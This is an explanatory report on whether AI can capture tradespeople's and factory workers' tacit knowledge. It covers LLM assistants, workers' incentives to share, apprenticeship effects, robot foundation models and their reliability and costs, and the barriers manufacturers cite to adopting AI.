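Human experts scored the assistant's answers out of ten for relevance and correctness. The test had 100 questions that needed one source of information and 60 that needed the settings model plus another source. On those 60, the best version scored 9.2 when the other source was the troubleshooting table, 7 when it was the manual and 5.4 when it was the internet. That version used GPT-4o, so a newer model would probably do better. The higher score with the troubleshooting table suggests that the interviews were worth the effort, although the three sets of questions may have differed in difficulty.

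The researchers also had GPT-4o grade the answers. On the 100 simpler questions, its scores for the best version had a correlation of −0.14 with the experts' scores, so they did not help predict which answers the experts would approve. At least with that model, checking the captured expertise still took experts' time, which the company was already short of.

These scores measure whether experts thought the advice looked right, not whether a beginner using IM-Chat would make fewer defective parts. The settings model also receives no information about the batch of plastic, although Lee, Kim and colleagues name variation in the plastic as one cause of changing quality. If a new batch behaves oddly on a day with normal temperature and humidity, the factory still needs someone who can work out why.

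### Asking workers on the job

An AI assistant can ask an operator about a problem the same day, while an interviewer may arrive months later, when the operator has forgotten the details. Kernan Freire, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge sharing in manufacturing using LLM-powered tools*, tried this at a detergent factory with the "five whys", a method of asking "why?" after each answer to trace a problem to its cause.

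Someone might report that the line stopped because a bottle jammed, that the bottle jammed because its label was loose, and that the label was loose because the glue was cold. Asking why twice more might reveal that the glue heater had been off overnight because the night shift now switches it off to save energy. A temperature sensor could have recorded the cold glue, but only a person could have explained why the heater was off.

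The assistant's language model checks each report for gaps and for conflicts with earlier reports. Expert operators then review the report before the assistant can use it to answer colleagues' questions. The assistant also searches the factory's manuals, but it keeps answers from manuals and reports separate so that users can tell official instructions from a colleague's experience.

Five operators and four managers tried the system. They liked having information at hand, but one worried about wasting time searching for a solution that nobody had reported, and another said questions had to be too specific to get a reliable answer. Participants also preferred to learn from a human expert when one was available. The trial was short and based on opinions, so it doesn't show whether the factory would solve problems faster or whether operators would still be filling in reports six months later.

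In a longer study, Kernan Freire, He and colleagues spent two years trying several assistants in factories, including early versions that researchers simulated, a voice assistant connected to a working production line, and chatbots built on language models. The 40 operators and managers who gave their views thought the assistants could help solve production problems faster, but they also raised concerns about surveillance, the extra work of contributing, and tension between operators and managers.

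The researchers deliberately limited the study to knowledge that people can readily put into words. If the assistant asked our mechanic why the bearing seemed worn, the mechanic would say the pump sounded wrong, and asking why again wouldn't add much. A recording of the sound would be more useful.

An assistant may also get guarded answers. Kernan Freire, He and colleagues note that factory managers often insist on being present when researchers interview operators, which can make the operators less open. An operator who knows the manager can read every report likewise has reason to leave out an unofficial shortcut or a mistake, though these may be the most useful things to record.

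### Learning from decisions and results

Workers don't have to explain anything if the company already has records of their decisions and the results. In an example from Marx and colleagues, a model trained on thousands of past paint inspections of car parts, labelled by people, learns to accept or reject a part without a written rule. When a new kind of part arrives, a person checks the model's decisions until it proves reliable. This is an illustration rather than a trial, and as the bridge inspections showed, such a model would also learn any mistakes that the inspectors shared.

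The best-known evidence for this method comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied an assistant that suggested replies to agents as they helped customers. Ide reports that the assistant raised agents' rate of resolving problems by 15 percent.

*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) explains how such a system can pass the habits of strong agents to weaker ones. AI firms often ask a client for recordings of its top performers. The transcripts may be labelled with call length and whether the agent was a top performer, so that developers can train the model to favour the questions and phrases top performers use. Weaker agents then receive these as suggestions. The top performers don't have to explain what they do well, which they may not know themselves.

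This works because the job is done in words. The company stores the customer's description of the problem, the agent's reply and the result in one record. Because many agents handle similar problems, the company can tell which agents handle them well. When the assistant suggests a reply, an agent can send it unchanged.

Pump repair has none of these advantages. Nobody records the noise, and two mechanics seldom repair the same fault under the same conditions, so it is hard to tell from the records which is better. And a mechanic who reads that a bolt should feel firm still has to learn what firm feels like. The 15 percent gain is therefore a poor guide to what an assistant could do for repair crews. It may be a better guide to parts of field services that already happen by phone or chat, such as diagnosing a fault before sending someone.

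A company can also copy office work by recording a screen. Software logs the clicks an employee makes while moving data between forms, then produces a program that repeats the routine. The recording captures the whole task because all of it happens on the computer.

### Recording hands and tools

Companies were digitising some manual skill decades ago, long before language models. They used "teach-and-repeat" methods, the nearest physical equivalent of a screen recording, in which a skilled worker guides a machine through a job and the machine records and repeats the movements. *Incentives for Digital Twins* (2025) credits these methods with laying the foundations for computer numerical control, in which a program steers a cutting tool.

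A machine that replays a recorded cut repeats the same movement even when the material has changed. If the tool starts to shake, the machine continues at the same speed, while a machinist would feel the shaking and slow the tool down. For a model to learn that adjustment, somebody would have to record many cuts in different pieces of metal, with a sensor that detects the shaking.

The choice of sensor matters more than the amount of footage. A camera on a fitter's helmet shows the order of the steps and where the hands go, but not how hard the fitter presses. A motion sensor on the wrist measures movement but misses most of what the fingers feel. A spanner that records twisting force would capture more of a fitter's ability to sense when a thread is about to strip than many hours of video would. With suitable sensors, recordings can capture somatic tacit knowledge, which is held in the body,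 and the same data can help train robots.

Recordings capture the standards of a trade less well. Video may show a joiner sanding a door for ten minutes and then stopping, but not whether the customer was happy with the door. A model could learn the usual standard from enough doors and customer responses. It would still have trouble with a new customer who wanted a rougher finish, unless someone had recorded that request.

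The simplest use of video is to show it to other workers, without training a model. Kernan Freire, He and colleagues describe an earlier project in which factory operators used a phone app to film their solutions to production problems for other operators to watch. The viewers could already do the physical work and had some experience, so the video only had to supply what they were missing. Even this use raises privacy problems. Another team, which used a role-playing game to collect experts' knowledge, decided against audio and video because of concerns about personal data and employee monitoring.

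### Who agrees to share?

Even without AI, sharing knowledge takes an employee's time, while most of the benefit goes to others. Some employees also hide what they know to keep their influence. For example, a mechanic is hard to dismiss if no one else can restart an old machine.

Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people mind more when AI will use their knowledge than when other professionals will, in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*. They recruited 61 professionals in management, sales, marketing and human resources. Each participant handled a realistic problem from their field, such as a customer demanding too large a discount, and explained their reasoning to simulated coworkers. A language model turned the answers into a reusable set of instructions, which participants could correct. The researchers then asked half of the participants whether other professionals could use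 the material, and the other half whether AI systems could.

| | Reuse by people | Reuse by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to share | 30 of 31 | 23 of 30 |
| Expected to lose influence that came from their expertise (1–7) | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Expected to lose control over how others interpreted their knowledge (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Would be more willing if they received credit (1–7) | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| Would be more willing if they could correct, restrict or withdraw it later (1–7) | 5.3 | 6.0 |

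The difference in willingness is based on seven refusals in one group and one in the other, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Still, the reasons people gave fit the result. Five people in the AI group mentioned that they might be replaced, compared with one in the group asked to share with other professionals. People in the second group more often said they wanted to help.

More than three quarters of the AI group agreed to share, so most people didn't refuse on principle. But they were in a paid study where sharing put no actual job at risk, and none of them did manual work. A fitter might worry less, because a system with a fitter's knowledge still can't fit a pipe. The company could, however, use that system to hire someone cheaper.

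Cullen and colleagues tested a similar idea on 1,039 employed Americans. Everyone watched a video about what AI can do at work, but only one group's version explained that companies can train AI on records of what employees do. That group was less willing to document its work and more willing to avoid monitoring. These were survey answers, and people may act differently when a manager asks.

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports a later version of the experiment, in which 971 people could earn a $10 bonus by letting researchers use their earlier survey answers as AI training data. Among those who had seen the explanation, 41 percent refused, compared with 25 percent of the others. The participants earned money from answering surveys, so an AI that answered surveys was a plausible competitor.

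### What would fair payment look like?

Cullen and colleagues also modeled the bargaining between a company and its workers. The company first employs people and records their work, then renegotiates their pay. By then it may have an AI system trained on those records, so it loses less if a worker leaves and can offer lower wages. Workers who expect this hold back some of their knowledge from the start. As a result, the company gets less work at first and a worse AI system later. Under some conditions, even the company ends up worse off than if AI didn't exist.

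One remedy is to let each worker sell their own data, which 70 percent of the workers who saw the explanation supported. But this can fail when workers know the same things. Suppose two mechanics have the same knowledge of a plant's pumps, and a system trained on either one's notes would be worth $40,000 to the company. The company needs only one set of notes and can buy it from either mechanic, so each has almost no bargaining power. If they sell together, the company can't build the system without their agreement, and splitting its value evenly with the company would give the mechanics $20,000 in total.

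This is why Cullen and colleagues favour collective ownership, although their model leaves out disagreements among the workers. The case for collective ownership may be weaker in an old factory where each mechanic knows different machines. One mechanic's notes wouldn't substitute for another's, so the mechanics would lose less by selling their notes separately.

If the model is right, experts also have less reason to withhold what they know as they near retirement. A mechanic who plans to leave next year has little future pay to protect, far less than a 35-year-old who has just become the only person able to repair a machine. Companies that fear losing expertise to retirement may therefore find their oldest experts the most willing to help, provided the companies ask in time and pay for the effort.

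Companies can sometimes collect the data without asking workers. In a 2024 OECD survey cited by Cullen and colleagues, about 90 percent of American firms said they monitored workers in some way. Three quarters collected data through such tools, and in 90 percent of those firms workers couldn't opt out. Monitoring can capture much of an office job. In physical work, a location tracker may show that a mechanic spent 40 minutes at a pump but not what the mechanic noticed there. The less a company can learn from automatic monitoring, the more it depends on workers who are willing to explain, label or demonstrate what they do.

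Money isn't the only possible reward for sharing knowledge. *Creating AI Coworkers*, an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a trial in which employees train an AI coworker by giving it their time and data. The researchers expect career worries to make employees put in less effort and limit who can use the AI coworker. They plan to test whether incentives tied to its performance can counteract this.

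### When beginners stop working beside experts

Even if a company records everything its mechanics know, it will still need new mechanics. People have traditionally learned such work as apprentices, doing simple jobs beside someone experienced. Ide asks what happens when machines take over those simple jobs.

In Ide's model, everyone spends the first part of a career as a novice and the second as an expert. Experts combine their skill with routine tasks done by novices or machines. A novice who works beside an expert becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. Novices have no savings and can't borrow against their future earnings, so they can pay for this training only by accepting lower wages, which can't fall below zero.

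In a hypothetical trade with 100 experts and 100 novices, each expert needs two novices. There are only enough novices for 50 experts, and in the model these are the best 50, so the whole next generation learns from the top half. If a machine then takes over some of the routine work and each expert needs only 1.25 novices, 80 experts can find enough help. Every novice still has a job, but some now learn from experts who previously wouldn't have trained anyone.

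The loss compounds with each generation. Skill grows by a factor of *n*<sup>θ</sup> per generation, where *n* is the number of novices per expert and θ measures how much experts differ in skill. If θ is 0.5, reducing *n* from 2 to 1.25 cuts growth from 41 percent a generation to 12 percent. Output rises at first, because the machine does the routine work better than novices did and more experts are working. Eventually, output falls below the level it would have reached without the machine.

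The market doesn't correct this by itself. Many novices would pay to work with the best experts, but the most they can offer is free labour. The best experts therefore don't fully account for the future income their novices would have earned, and may automate too much. Whether society loses depends on how much weight it gives to the future.

A 2025 version of the paper estimates that automating 5 percent of entry-level tasks in the United States would lower the annual growth of output per person by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30 percent would lower it by about 0.35 points. Ide combines these figures with other economists' forecasts of a one-time gain from AI. In the 30 percent case, a gain of 7 percent disappears within 20 years, and by 2100 output is about 14 percent lower than it would have been without AI.

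Ide calls this a rough calculation, not a forecast, and leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up innovation. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that passing on tacit knowledge accounts for about 65 percent of growth. If the true share were half that, Ide's formula would give a loss of about 0.08 points instead of 0.35 in the larger case.

The evidence on young workers is mixed. Ide cites one study that found firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9 percent compared with other firms, and a Danish study that found little effect on earnings. None of this work tests the model's central mechanism by following displaced beginners to see whether they end up with worse mentors.

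The most relevant study to factories, from Brazil, found that AI seemed to displace younger workers in administrative jobs but help them in production jobs. That makes sense if apprentices mainly carry, hold, cut and fetch things, since current AI can do little of that. For now, AI probably threatens the training of a builder's junior estimator more than that of an apprentice plumber. If robots improve, physical trades could face the same problem. Ide points to research showing that the practical skills of junior medical staff deteriorated after hospitals adopted surgical robots.

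Automation can also leave learning unharmed or even improve it. An apprentice learns no less if a machine takes over sweeping the floor. If machines save an experienced electrician enough supervision time to run three sites instead of two, the electrician might train more apprentices in total. In the model, this happens only when the machines are much more productive than novices and free the expert's time.

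### Can AI do the teaching?

One reply to Ide is that a system that has learned from experts can also teach beginners. The customer-support assistant spread good habits much faster than sitting next to a top agent would have. An apprentice could ask a similar assistant about hundreds of faults, including some their mentor had never seen.

Ide accepts part of this. In the 2025 version, AI assistants make up for some of the lost growth by helping people who learned too little early in their careers. But the assistants also give beginners less reason to learn through practice, since help will be available later. The newer version leaves open the effect of AI teaching.

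An AI assistant can tell a trade apprentice why a thread strips and list the warning signs, but the apprentice still has to learn by hand, tightening many bolts and probably ruining a few. A company could check how much its trainees have learned by occasionally having them work without the assistant.

WashU's *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market* reports a survey in which most workers agreed that the simple work of junior employees builds skills for more advanced jobs. The researchers also conclude that workers who respond to AI by increasing both their effort and their learning will gain the most. Beginners can do this only if their employers leave them some routine work to learn from.

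Marx and colleagues suggest that companies should sometimes give people tasks a machine could do, so that they keep the skill to step in when something unusual happens. An employer may hesitate to pay for this practice if the apprentice could leave for a competitor the following year. One inexpensive version would be for apprentices to diagnose a pump before seeing the assistant's answer, then open the pump to see which diagnosis was right. If they noted what they heard and what they found, they would also create the examples that the assistant needs.

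## How much of the physical work can robots do?

Robots do much of the welding, lifting and moving in factories where the same part arrives in the same position all day. They do very little repair or construction work, because the object and its surroundings change from one job to the next. New AI models handle these changes much better than older robot software, but they still fail too often to finish long jobs alone in unfamiliar places.

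### Five million robots

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59 percent of them in China and about 6 percent in the United States.

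The International Federation of Robotics (2026) reported in November that the world average is now 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. South Korea has 1,066. It makes a lot of cars and electronics, which suit robots, so other countries couldn't all match it. But the sevenfold gap suggests that many factories elsewhere could use far more of the kinds of robots already on sale.

The first industrial robot, Unimate, started work in 1961. Sixty years later, 12 percent of US manufacturing plants used robots, as Goldschlag notes, and even among plants making cars, aircraft and other transportation equipment, the share was only 31 percent. A small workshop counts the same as a car plant in these percentages, so if large plants are more likely to use robots, the share of factory workers whose plants have them must be higher.

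### Why the robot stays beside the conveyor

Engineers traditionally program a robot arm to follow a fixed path. A clamp holds each part in the same position, so the arm can weld it accurately without finding it first. Setting this up is expensive, but a company can spread the cost over a long production run. A $120,000 installation costs 24 cents per weld if it makes 500,000 welds, but $2,400 per weld if the company needs only 50.

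Repairs are closer to the second case. A mechanic who replaces a worn pump bearing may find one bolt rusted solid and another hidden behind a pipe that isn't on the drawing. The next pump will have different problems. On a building site, the robot also has to cross an unfinished floor to reach a wall that may be 2 cm from where the design shows it. People adjust to all this easily, as Moravec's paradox describes, but a robot running a fixed program would need a new path every time.

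Variety can make this kind of automation impractical indoors too. Ultra, which supplies robots that pack online orders, says conventional automation was usually too rigid for the work because the items, the soft packaging and the customers' procedures vary so much. Its account appears in *The Physical Intelligence Layer* by Physical Intelligence (2026), the American company whose models Ultra uses.

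### From a demonstration to a movement

A robot foundation model is a large model trained on many robots and tasks that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe one that Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026. Training works roughly as follows:

1. The developers start with a model that already connects pictures with words, in this case a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It can identify a fridge handle but can't move an arm.
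2. People operate robots by remote control. A computer records the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the commands that moved them.
3. Annotators describe the steps in each recording, score its quality from 1 to 5 and mark mistakes.
4. The model learns to predict the next short run of movements from what came before. A smaller network attached to it, with 860 million parameters, generates the movements.

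Training adjusts the parameters θ to maximize the average of log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *o*, *C*). Here π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *o*, *C*) is the probability the model gives to *a*, the movements that followed in the recording, given the recent images and joint positions *o* and the instruction *C*, which includes notes on speed and quality.

The notes matter because people do the same task in different ways. If one operator reaches round a cup to the left and another to the right, a model that averages the two will hit the cup. With the notes, the model can learn even from clumsy or failed attempts, and the software can then prompt it for fast, high-quality work. Some standards are hard to put into words, such as how a neatly folded T-shirt looks (an example from Ai and colleagues). A second model therefore generates a picture of how the scene should look shortly afterwards, and the robot aims for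 that.

The model generates a short sequence of movements, the robot carries out some of them, and the model then generates a new sequence from new images. If a towel slips, the next images show it, and the model can adjust the movements.

These recordings digitise tacit knowledge without the operator having to explain a grip. But the inputs that Ai and colleagues list are camera images and joint positions, which do not include touch. A fitter can feel a thread start to strip, whereas this model would have to infer it from how the spanner moved. The model can still peel vegetables and work an espresso machine, so camera images are more useful than one might expect for tasks that involve some pressure.

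### Where the recordings come from

Robot models had no ready-made archive of training data like the online text that language models learned from. A cooking video shows a hand chopping an onion, but not the commands a robot's joints would need to do the same. To record those commands, someone has to operate a robot, and an hour of data takes at least an hour of work.

*XPolicyLab* (2026), a project for comparing robot models, cites a model that the Chinese company Xiaomi trained on more than 100,000 hours of movements recorded in the real world. If an operator records 2,000 hours a year, recording 100,000 hours would take 50 operators a year.

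Recording people doing things with their own hands is much cheaper. In August, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model trained on more than a million hours of first-person video. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, says its collection of human behaviour, Index, grows by about 35 minutes every second. That is equivalent to about 2,100 people recording around the clock, and would produce a million hours in about 20 days.

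The shortage of data on everyday movements is therefore easing quickly. Data on the skilled trades may take longer to accumulate, because people handle cups and doors every day but rarely replace pump seals. A company that wants a robot to replace seals will probably still have to record its own mechanics doing the job. Developers also still need some recordings from robots, because a robot's gripper differs from a human hand.

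### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure tested whether a robot could work in places it had never been. It rented 30 homes around San Francisco and had humanoid robots running a model called Helix 2.5 tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. According to Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety even once.

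Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that the robots succeeded in 56 percent of trials. A model with the same design and task training, but without the earlier training on Index, succeeded in 9 percent. Both models had learned these three tasks in other places, so the trials tested them on new homes and objects rather than new tasks.

The result is good evidence that recordings of people help robots in unfamiliar surroundings, but it probably exaggerates the progress since Figure's previous model. As Wallstreetcn points out, the weaker model in this test started from random numbers, while the previous model started from an existing model of pictures and language.

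Robots are also managing longer tasks. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence introduced a form of memory that helps robots keep track of what they have already done in tasks lasting more than ten minutes. General-purpose models can also help with planning. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry to a competition held in simulation, where mistakes cause no physical damage. A robot model handled most of the tasks, but the team gave 14 to an agent based on GPT-6 Astra, which had solved some that the robot model could not.

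A robot that has the skill for a task can still score low because its instructions are poor. In *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup*, reposted by BusinessGhana, a researcher recalls an air-fryer task that succeeded 5 percent of the time. After the team spent about half an hour improving the instructions, the success rate was 95 percent. A repair firm might see similar improvements, but it would need someone who knew the job well enough to explain it to the robot.

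### A job with 20 steps

Even a 95 percent success rate per step is not very good when a job has many steps. Suppose replacing a pump bearing takes 20 steps and every one has to succeed. If failures are independent and the robot succeeds at each step with probability *p*, it completes the job with probability *p*<sup>20</sup>, which is about 36 percent when *p* is 95 percent.

| Success rate per step | Jobs completed with no retries | Jobs completed with one retry allowed at each step | Calls for help per 100 jobs if a person fixes every failed step |
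|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 95% | 100 |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% | 20 |
| 99.9% | 98% | more than 99.9% | 2 |

The third column shows how much the ability to recover matters. Its figures assume that the robot always detects a failure, the failure does no lasting damage, and the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. A robot that drops a towel can pick it up and try again, but one that snaps a bolt can't undo the damage. A robot that succeeds at 95 percent of steps would complete about 59 percent of jobs, instead of 95 percent, if it could retry only half of its failures.

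The same arithmetic applies to Figure's result. Suppose tidying a room meant picking up 14 toys and nothing else. A robot that tidied 9 percent of rooms would pick up about 84 percent of the toys it tried to, and one that tidied 56 percent of rooms would pick up about 96 percent. To tidy 99 percent of rooms, a robot could fail to pick up only about one toy in 1,400.

Real failures aren't independent, so two robots with the same average success rate per step can complete very different shares of their jobs. One robot might do every step correctly except in the 5 percent of basements that are too dark for its cameras, where it can do nothing. Another might fail at the same step of every 20-step job. Both succeed at 95 percent of steps, but the first completes 95 percent of its jobs and the second completes none. The second could still be useful, because the company would know which step needs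 a person.

Human help can make an imperfect robot worth using long before it can work alone. Ultra's robot packed real orders for a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy, with remote staff stepping in when it got stuck. If that percentage refers to time, the robot needed about 17 minutes of help in an eight-hour shift, so one remote worker could look after several robots. Packing would slow down when more than one robot needed help at once. If robots get stuck at random moments, that would happen about 5 percent of the time with ten robots and 16 percent with 20.

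This arrangement works better in warehouses than for repairs. In a warehouse, a remote worker can guide a gripper to a different corner of a parcel, and someone on the floor can clear a jam. If a robot strips a thread in a customer's basement, the company has to send a mechanic, a visit the robot was meant to make unnecessary.

### Fleets, pilots and videos

Robots that carry things are the largest group outside the traditional production line. Companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 117,500 of them for transport and logistics, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which reprints an IFR press release. Most of the others guide visitors, clean floors or do similarly narrow jobs.

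Humanoid robots get more attention, but only about 7,000 full-size ones were sold for professional use in 2025. That number overstates how many are working. In Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, says that many went to research institutions or to companies that use them to generate training data. Carmakers, among the first to try humanoids, had "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" in their plants. The IFR says most current uses are specialised and often require a person to control the robot remotely.

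Non-humanoid robots that use foundation models seem closer to ordinary commercial work. Ultra says it has a fleet earning revenue across the United States and is heading towards hundreds of deployments, which implies that it had fewer than that in February 2026. Weave's robots fold laundry at a San Francisco laundromat, with remote help. When Physical Intelligence included Weave's own recordings in the early training of its model, interventions per load fell by half. A company's own data therefore still makes a large difference, even with a model that has learned from many other robots.

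Other examples are demonstrations so far. In Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), a robot made by Almond smooths the rough edges of spacers that go into its own body. Almond's team achieved this after four days of work with the model, which is impressive for a new manufacturing task. But a short video can't show how many spacers the robot would spoil in a month.

Zhang, whose paper on factory agents was mentioned earlier, judged in May 2026 that neither robot models nor planning agents were reliable enough for unsupervised industrial use. Figure's test came later, but its 56 percent success rate in homes would hardly change that judgement.

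### Building sites and inspection rounds

Construction robots are increasingly moving from pilot projects into regular use, according to idw's *World Robotics Service Robots 2026* (2026), a German press release about the IFR's yearbook. The machines on sale mostly repeat one action in many places, such as drilling holes in ceilings, printing full-size floor plans on the concrete, or tying reinforcing bars.

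A ceiling-drilling robot gets the position of each hole from the building information model (BIM) and takes over the tiring work of drilling hundreds of holes overhead, which people are glad to give up. Somebody still has to clear the floor, bring the robot to the room, change worn drill bits and hang the pipes afterwards. Poor records can also limit construction robots, as they can office software. If a crew has moved a duct without updating the BIM, the robot will drill holes in the wrong place.

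Heavy machinery is another promising area, because some of its work is repetitive even though sites vary. Physical Intelligence shows a wheel loader in Utah loading material into a dump truck on a commercial job, with nobody inside the machine. The loader came from Actor, a company that deploys autonomous heavy machinery. Loading is a short cycle, and a scoop can land 10 cm off without harm, an error that would make a pipe joint useless. The example doesn't show how often a person outside the machine had to take over.

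Inspection avoids much of the difficulty because the robot usually doesn't have to touch anything. A four-legged robot like Boston Dynamics' Spot can climb stairs and carry ordinary and heat-sensing cameras and a microphone around a plant. A drone can photograph a roof or the underside of a bridge without scaffolding. People still plan the routes, step in when a door is closed or wind grounds a drone, judge most of the doubtful images and do any repairs.

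A walking robot could supply the missing sound record for the pump that sounded wrong to a passing mechanic. If it passed the sauce company's 40 pumps twice a day, it would make 29,200 recordings a year from roughly the same positions, without anyone fitting 40 microphones. The company would still have only about eight failures a year to match with the sounds, but it would have recordings from the days before each one, and mechanics could add what they found when they opened the pump.

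### What a robot costs

The robot may be a small part of the total cost. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* puts the value of a year's industrial robot installations at $16.7 billion. If that refers to the 542,000 robots that factories installed in 2024, the average price was about $31,000 per robot. The buyer usually also needs a gripper, safety barriers, changes to the conveyor and someone to program and test the system.

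Suppose the sauce company wants a robot to stack boxes at the end of its line. The arm costs $31,000, the equipment and programming around it cost $90,000, and production lost during installation costs $20,000. Maintenance and supervision cost $15,000 a year, and the robot replaces one worker per shift, who costs $50,000 a year. All the figures except the price of the arm are invented to illustrate which costs matter.

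| Situation | Cost at the start | Saving per year | Time to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shift a day | $141,000 | $35,000 | 4.0 years |
| Two shifts a day | $141,000 | $85,000 | 1.7 years |
| One shift, arm at half price | $125,500 | $35,000 | 3.6 years |
| One shift, equipment and programming at a third of the price | $81,000 | $35,000 | 2.3 years |
| One shift, with $30,000 of reprogramming each year for new boxes | $141,000 | $5,000 | 28 years |

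Halving the price of the arm makes little difference. Cheaper installation helps much more, and frequent product changes can make the robot a bad investment. Foundation models could therefore help most by reducing the programming. If a worker could show the robot how to handle a new box in an afternoon, the figures in the last row would be close to those in the first. The company would still have to pay for the model and any remote help, but perhaps less than $30,000 a year.

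Automating repair is harder to justify because each kind of repair is rare. If each of the company's eight pump failures a year takes a mechanic four hours at $40 an hour, the labor costs $1,280 a year, which is too little to pay for a robot that only repairs pumps. A repair robot has to handle many kinds of job, or travel between many customers, to compete with a person who already does both.

Renting can reduce the risk. Under "robots as a service", the supplier owns the machine and the customer pays to use it. LiveNews.co.nz reports that this is already the main way of supplying transport and logistics robots in the United States. A small builder might rent a drilling robot for a week but never buy one. The supplier must then keep the robot in use on other sites and pay to move it each time.

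### How fast could this change?

Judging by earlier technologies, robots will probably take a long time to spread. Besides the sixty years of industrial robots, Goldschlag cites electric motors, which took 45 years from their first use in a factory to supply 78 percent of capacity across the industry. Computers spread faster, but the share of employed American adults using one at work still took 13 years to rise from about a quarter to a half. Companies tend to keep machines until they wear out, and a new machine often requires a different layout and different skills.

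The IFR expects steady growth in industrial robot installations, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7 percent a year. The number of robots in use grew by 9 percent in 2025. If the world's average number of robots per factory worker also grew by 9 percent a year, it would take about 23 years to reach South Korea's present level.

People who expect faster progress think better models and mass production will break this pattern. Bank of America researchers cited by Reuters estimate that manufacturers will ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. The 2026 figure is about 13 times the IFR's count of humanoids for 2025, but the IFR excludes consumer and military humanoids, so the two figures may not cover the same machines. The 2030 figure would exceed the IFR's forecast for all industrial robots in 2029.

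Investors also have mixed views. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company was seeking at least $1 billion in October. A month earlier, *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (Euronews, 2026) reported that Boston Dynamics had shelved a stock market listing and that Chinese regulators were slowing a rush of listings by humanoid makers. Investment can fund factories and recordings, but it doesn't prove that customers will find the robots worth their cost.

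The optimists' best argument is that software can improve hardware that companies already own. A packing robot can switch to a new model that makes fewer mistakes without anyone rebuilding the warehouse, and Ultra saw its robots improve this way over three generations of models. The 5 million robots already in factories would need cameras and a controller that can run such models to benefit, and many do one repeated task so well that they have little to gain.

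Progress will probably be fastest where a company can put a better model into a machine that already suits the work, such as a packing arm or a wheel loader. A robot that can enter an unfamiliar basement and replace a pump bearing needs a capable body, a sense of touch or a good substitute, and a very low failure rate. Even if a laboratory built such a robot next year, manufacturers would still have to produce it in large numbers, and repair firms would have to learn which jobs they could trust it with.

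## Is missing data the main obstacle, or are cost and organisation?

Manufacturers give cost and the lack of a clear use as their main reasons for not using AI. Either reason can stem from a data problem, and companies that do adopt AI seem to run into data problems later. The most detailed study of American factories suggests that AI made many of them less productive at first, partly because they gave up practices that drew on their employees' knowledge.

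### What plant managers blame

Only about 23 percent of the American plants in the 2021 survey used any AI, although nearly all stored some information digitally. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports what managers said had prevented or delayed the use of AI.

| Reason | Share of plants |
|---|---|
| Cost | 43% |
| No application or business use | 28% |
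| Lack of AI expertise at the plant | 12% |
| Employees' attitudes to AI | 9% |
| Uncertainty about regulations or industry standards | 1% |

The published list has no entry for poor or missing data. A manager with inadequate records would have had to choose another reason, and cost would be a natural choice, because installing sensors and cleaning up old records costs money. So the 43 percent can't all count as evidence against the missing-data explanation.

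About 65 percent of plants in the survey used predictive analytics, so at least 42 percent of all plants used it without using any AI. Those plants had enough data to forecast something, though it may have been sales rather than machine failures, so a complete lack of data can't be why they didn't use AI.

Cost is an obstacle in its own right. *Checking In on the AI Revolution* (2026), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, says some large deployments cost more than a million dollars before integration, training or lost production. A factory could spend the same money on a new machine with a more predictable return. If a $1 million system cut annual costs by 2 percent, a plant that spends $50 million a year would recover the money in one year, but a workshop that spends $2.5 million a year would need 20 years.

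Few managers know in advance that the saving will be 2 percent. According to the Manufacturers Alliance (2026), an industry association, executives are putting off big investments in AI more because they can't see where it will pay than because they doubt the technology. Uncertainty about tariffs also makes them reluctant to build new plants, so most are trying AI in their existing ones.

### "Not applicable"

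The Census Bureau asked a similar question in the winter of 2025–26, but only of businesses that didn't plan to use AI in the next six months. Smith reports in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* that about 63 percent of these businesses in North Carolina said AI was not applicable to them. Lack of knowledge about AI and worries about privacy or security came next, at about 22 percent each. Only 7 percent mentioned cost, and 6 percent mentioned a lack of skilled workers. The state's AI use closely matches the national rate, but these figures combine all industries, so construction firms may have answered differently.

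Factories were thus about six times as likely to mention cost. The two groups were probably thinking of different products, since a chatbot subscription costs far less than an inspection system for a production line. The people answering also differed, which matters because a business that considers AI irrelevant has no reason to find out the price.

"Not applicable" can be a sound judgement, since a roofer with two employees and a full order book may have nothing that AI would noticeably improve. The answer can also come from not knowing what AI does, which some businesses gave as their reason.

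But sometimes a business sees no use for AI because it lacks the data that would show one. If a vendor offered the sauce company a system to predict pump failures, the manager would ask how many failures it would catch. With only eight failures a year and no detailed recordings of them, nobody could say. The manager might reasonably say that AI had no business use at the plant, though a few years of better records might change that.

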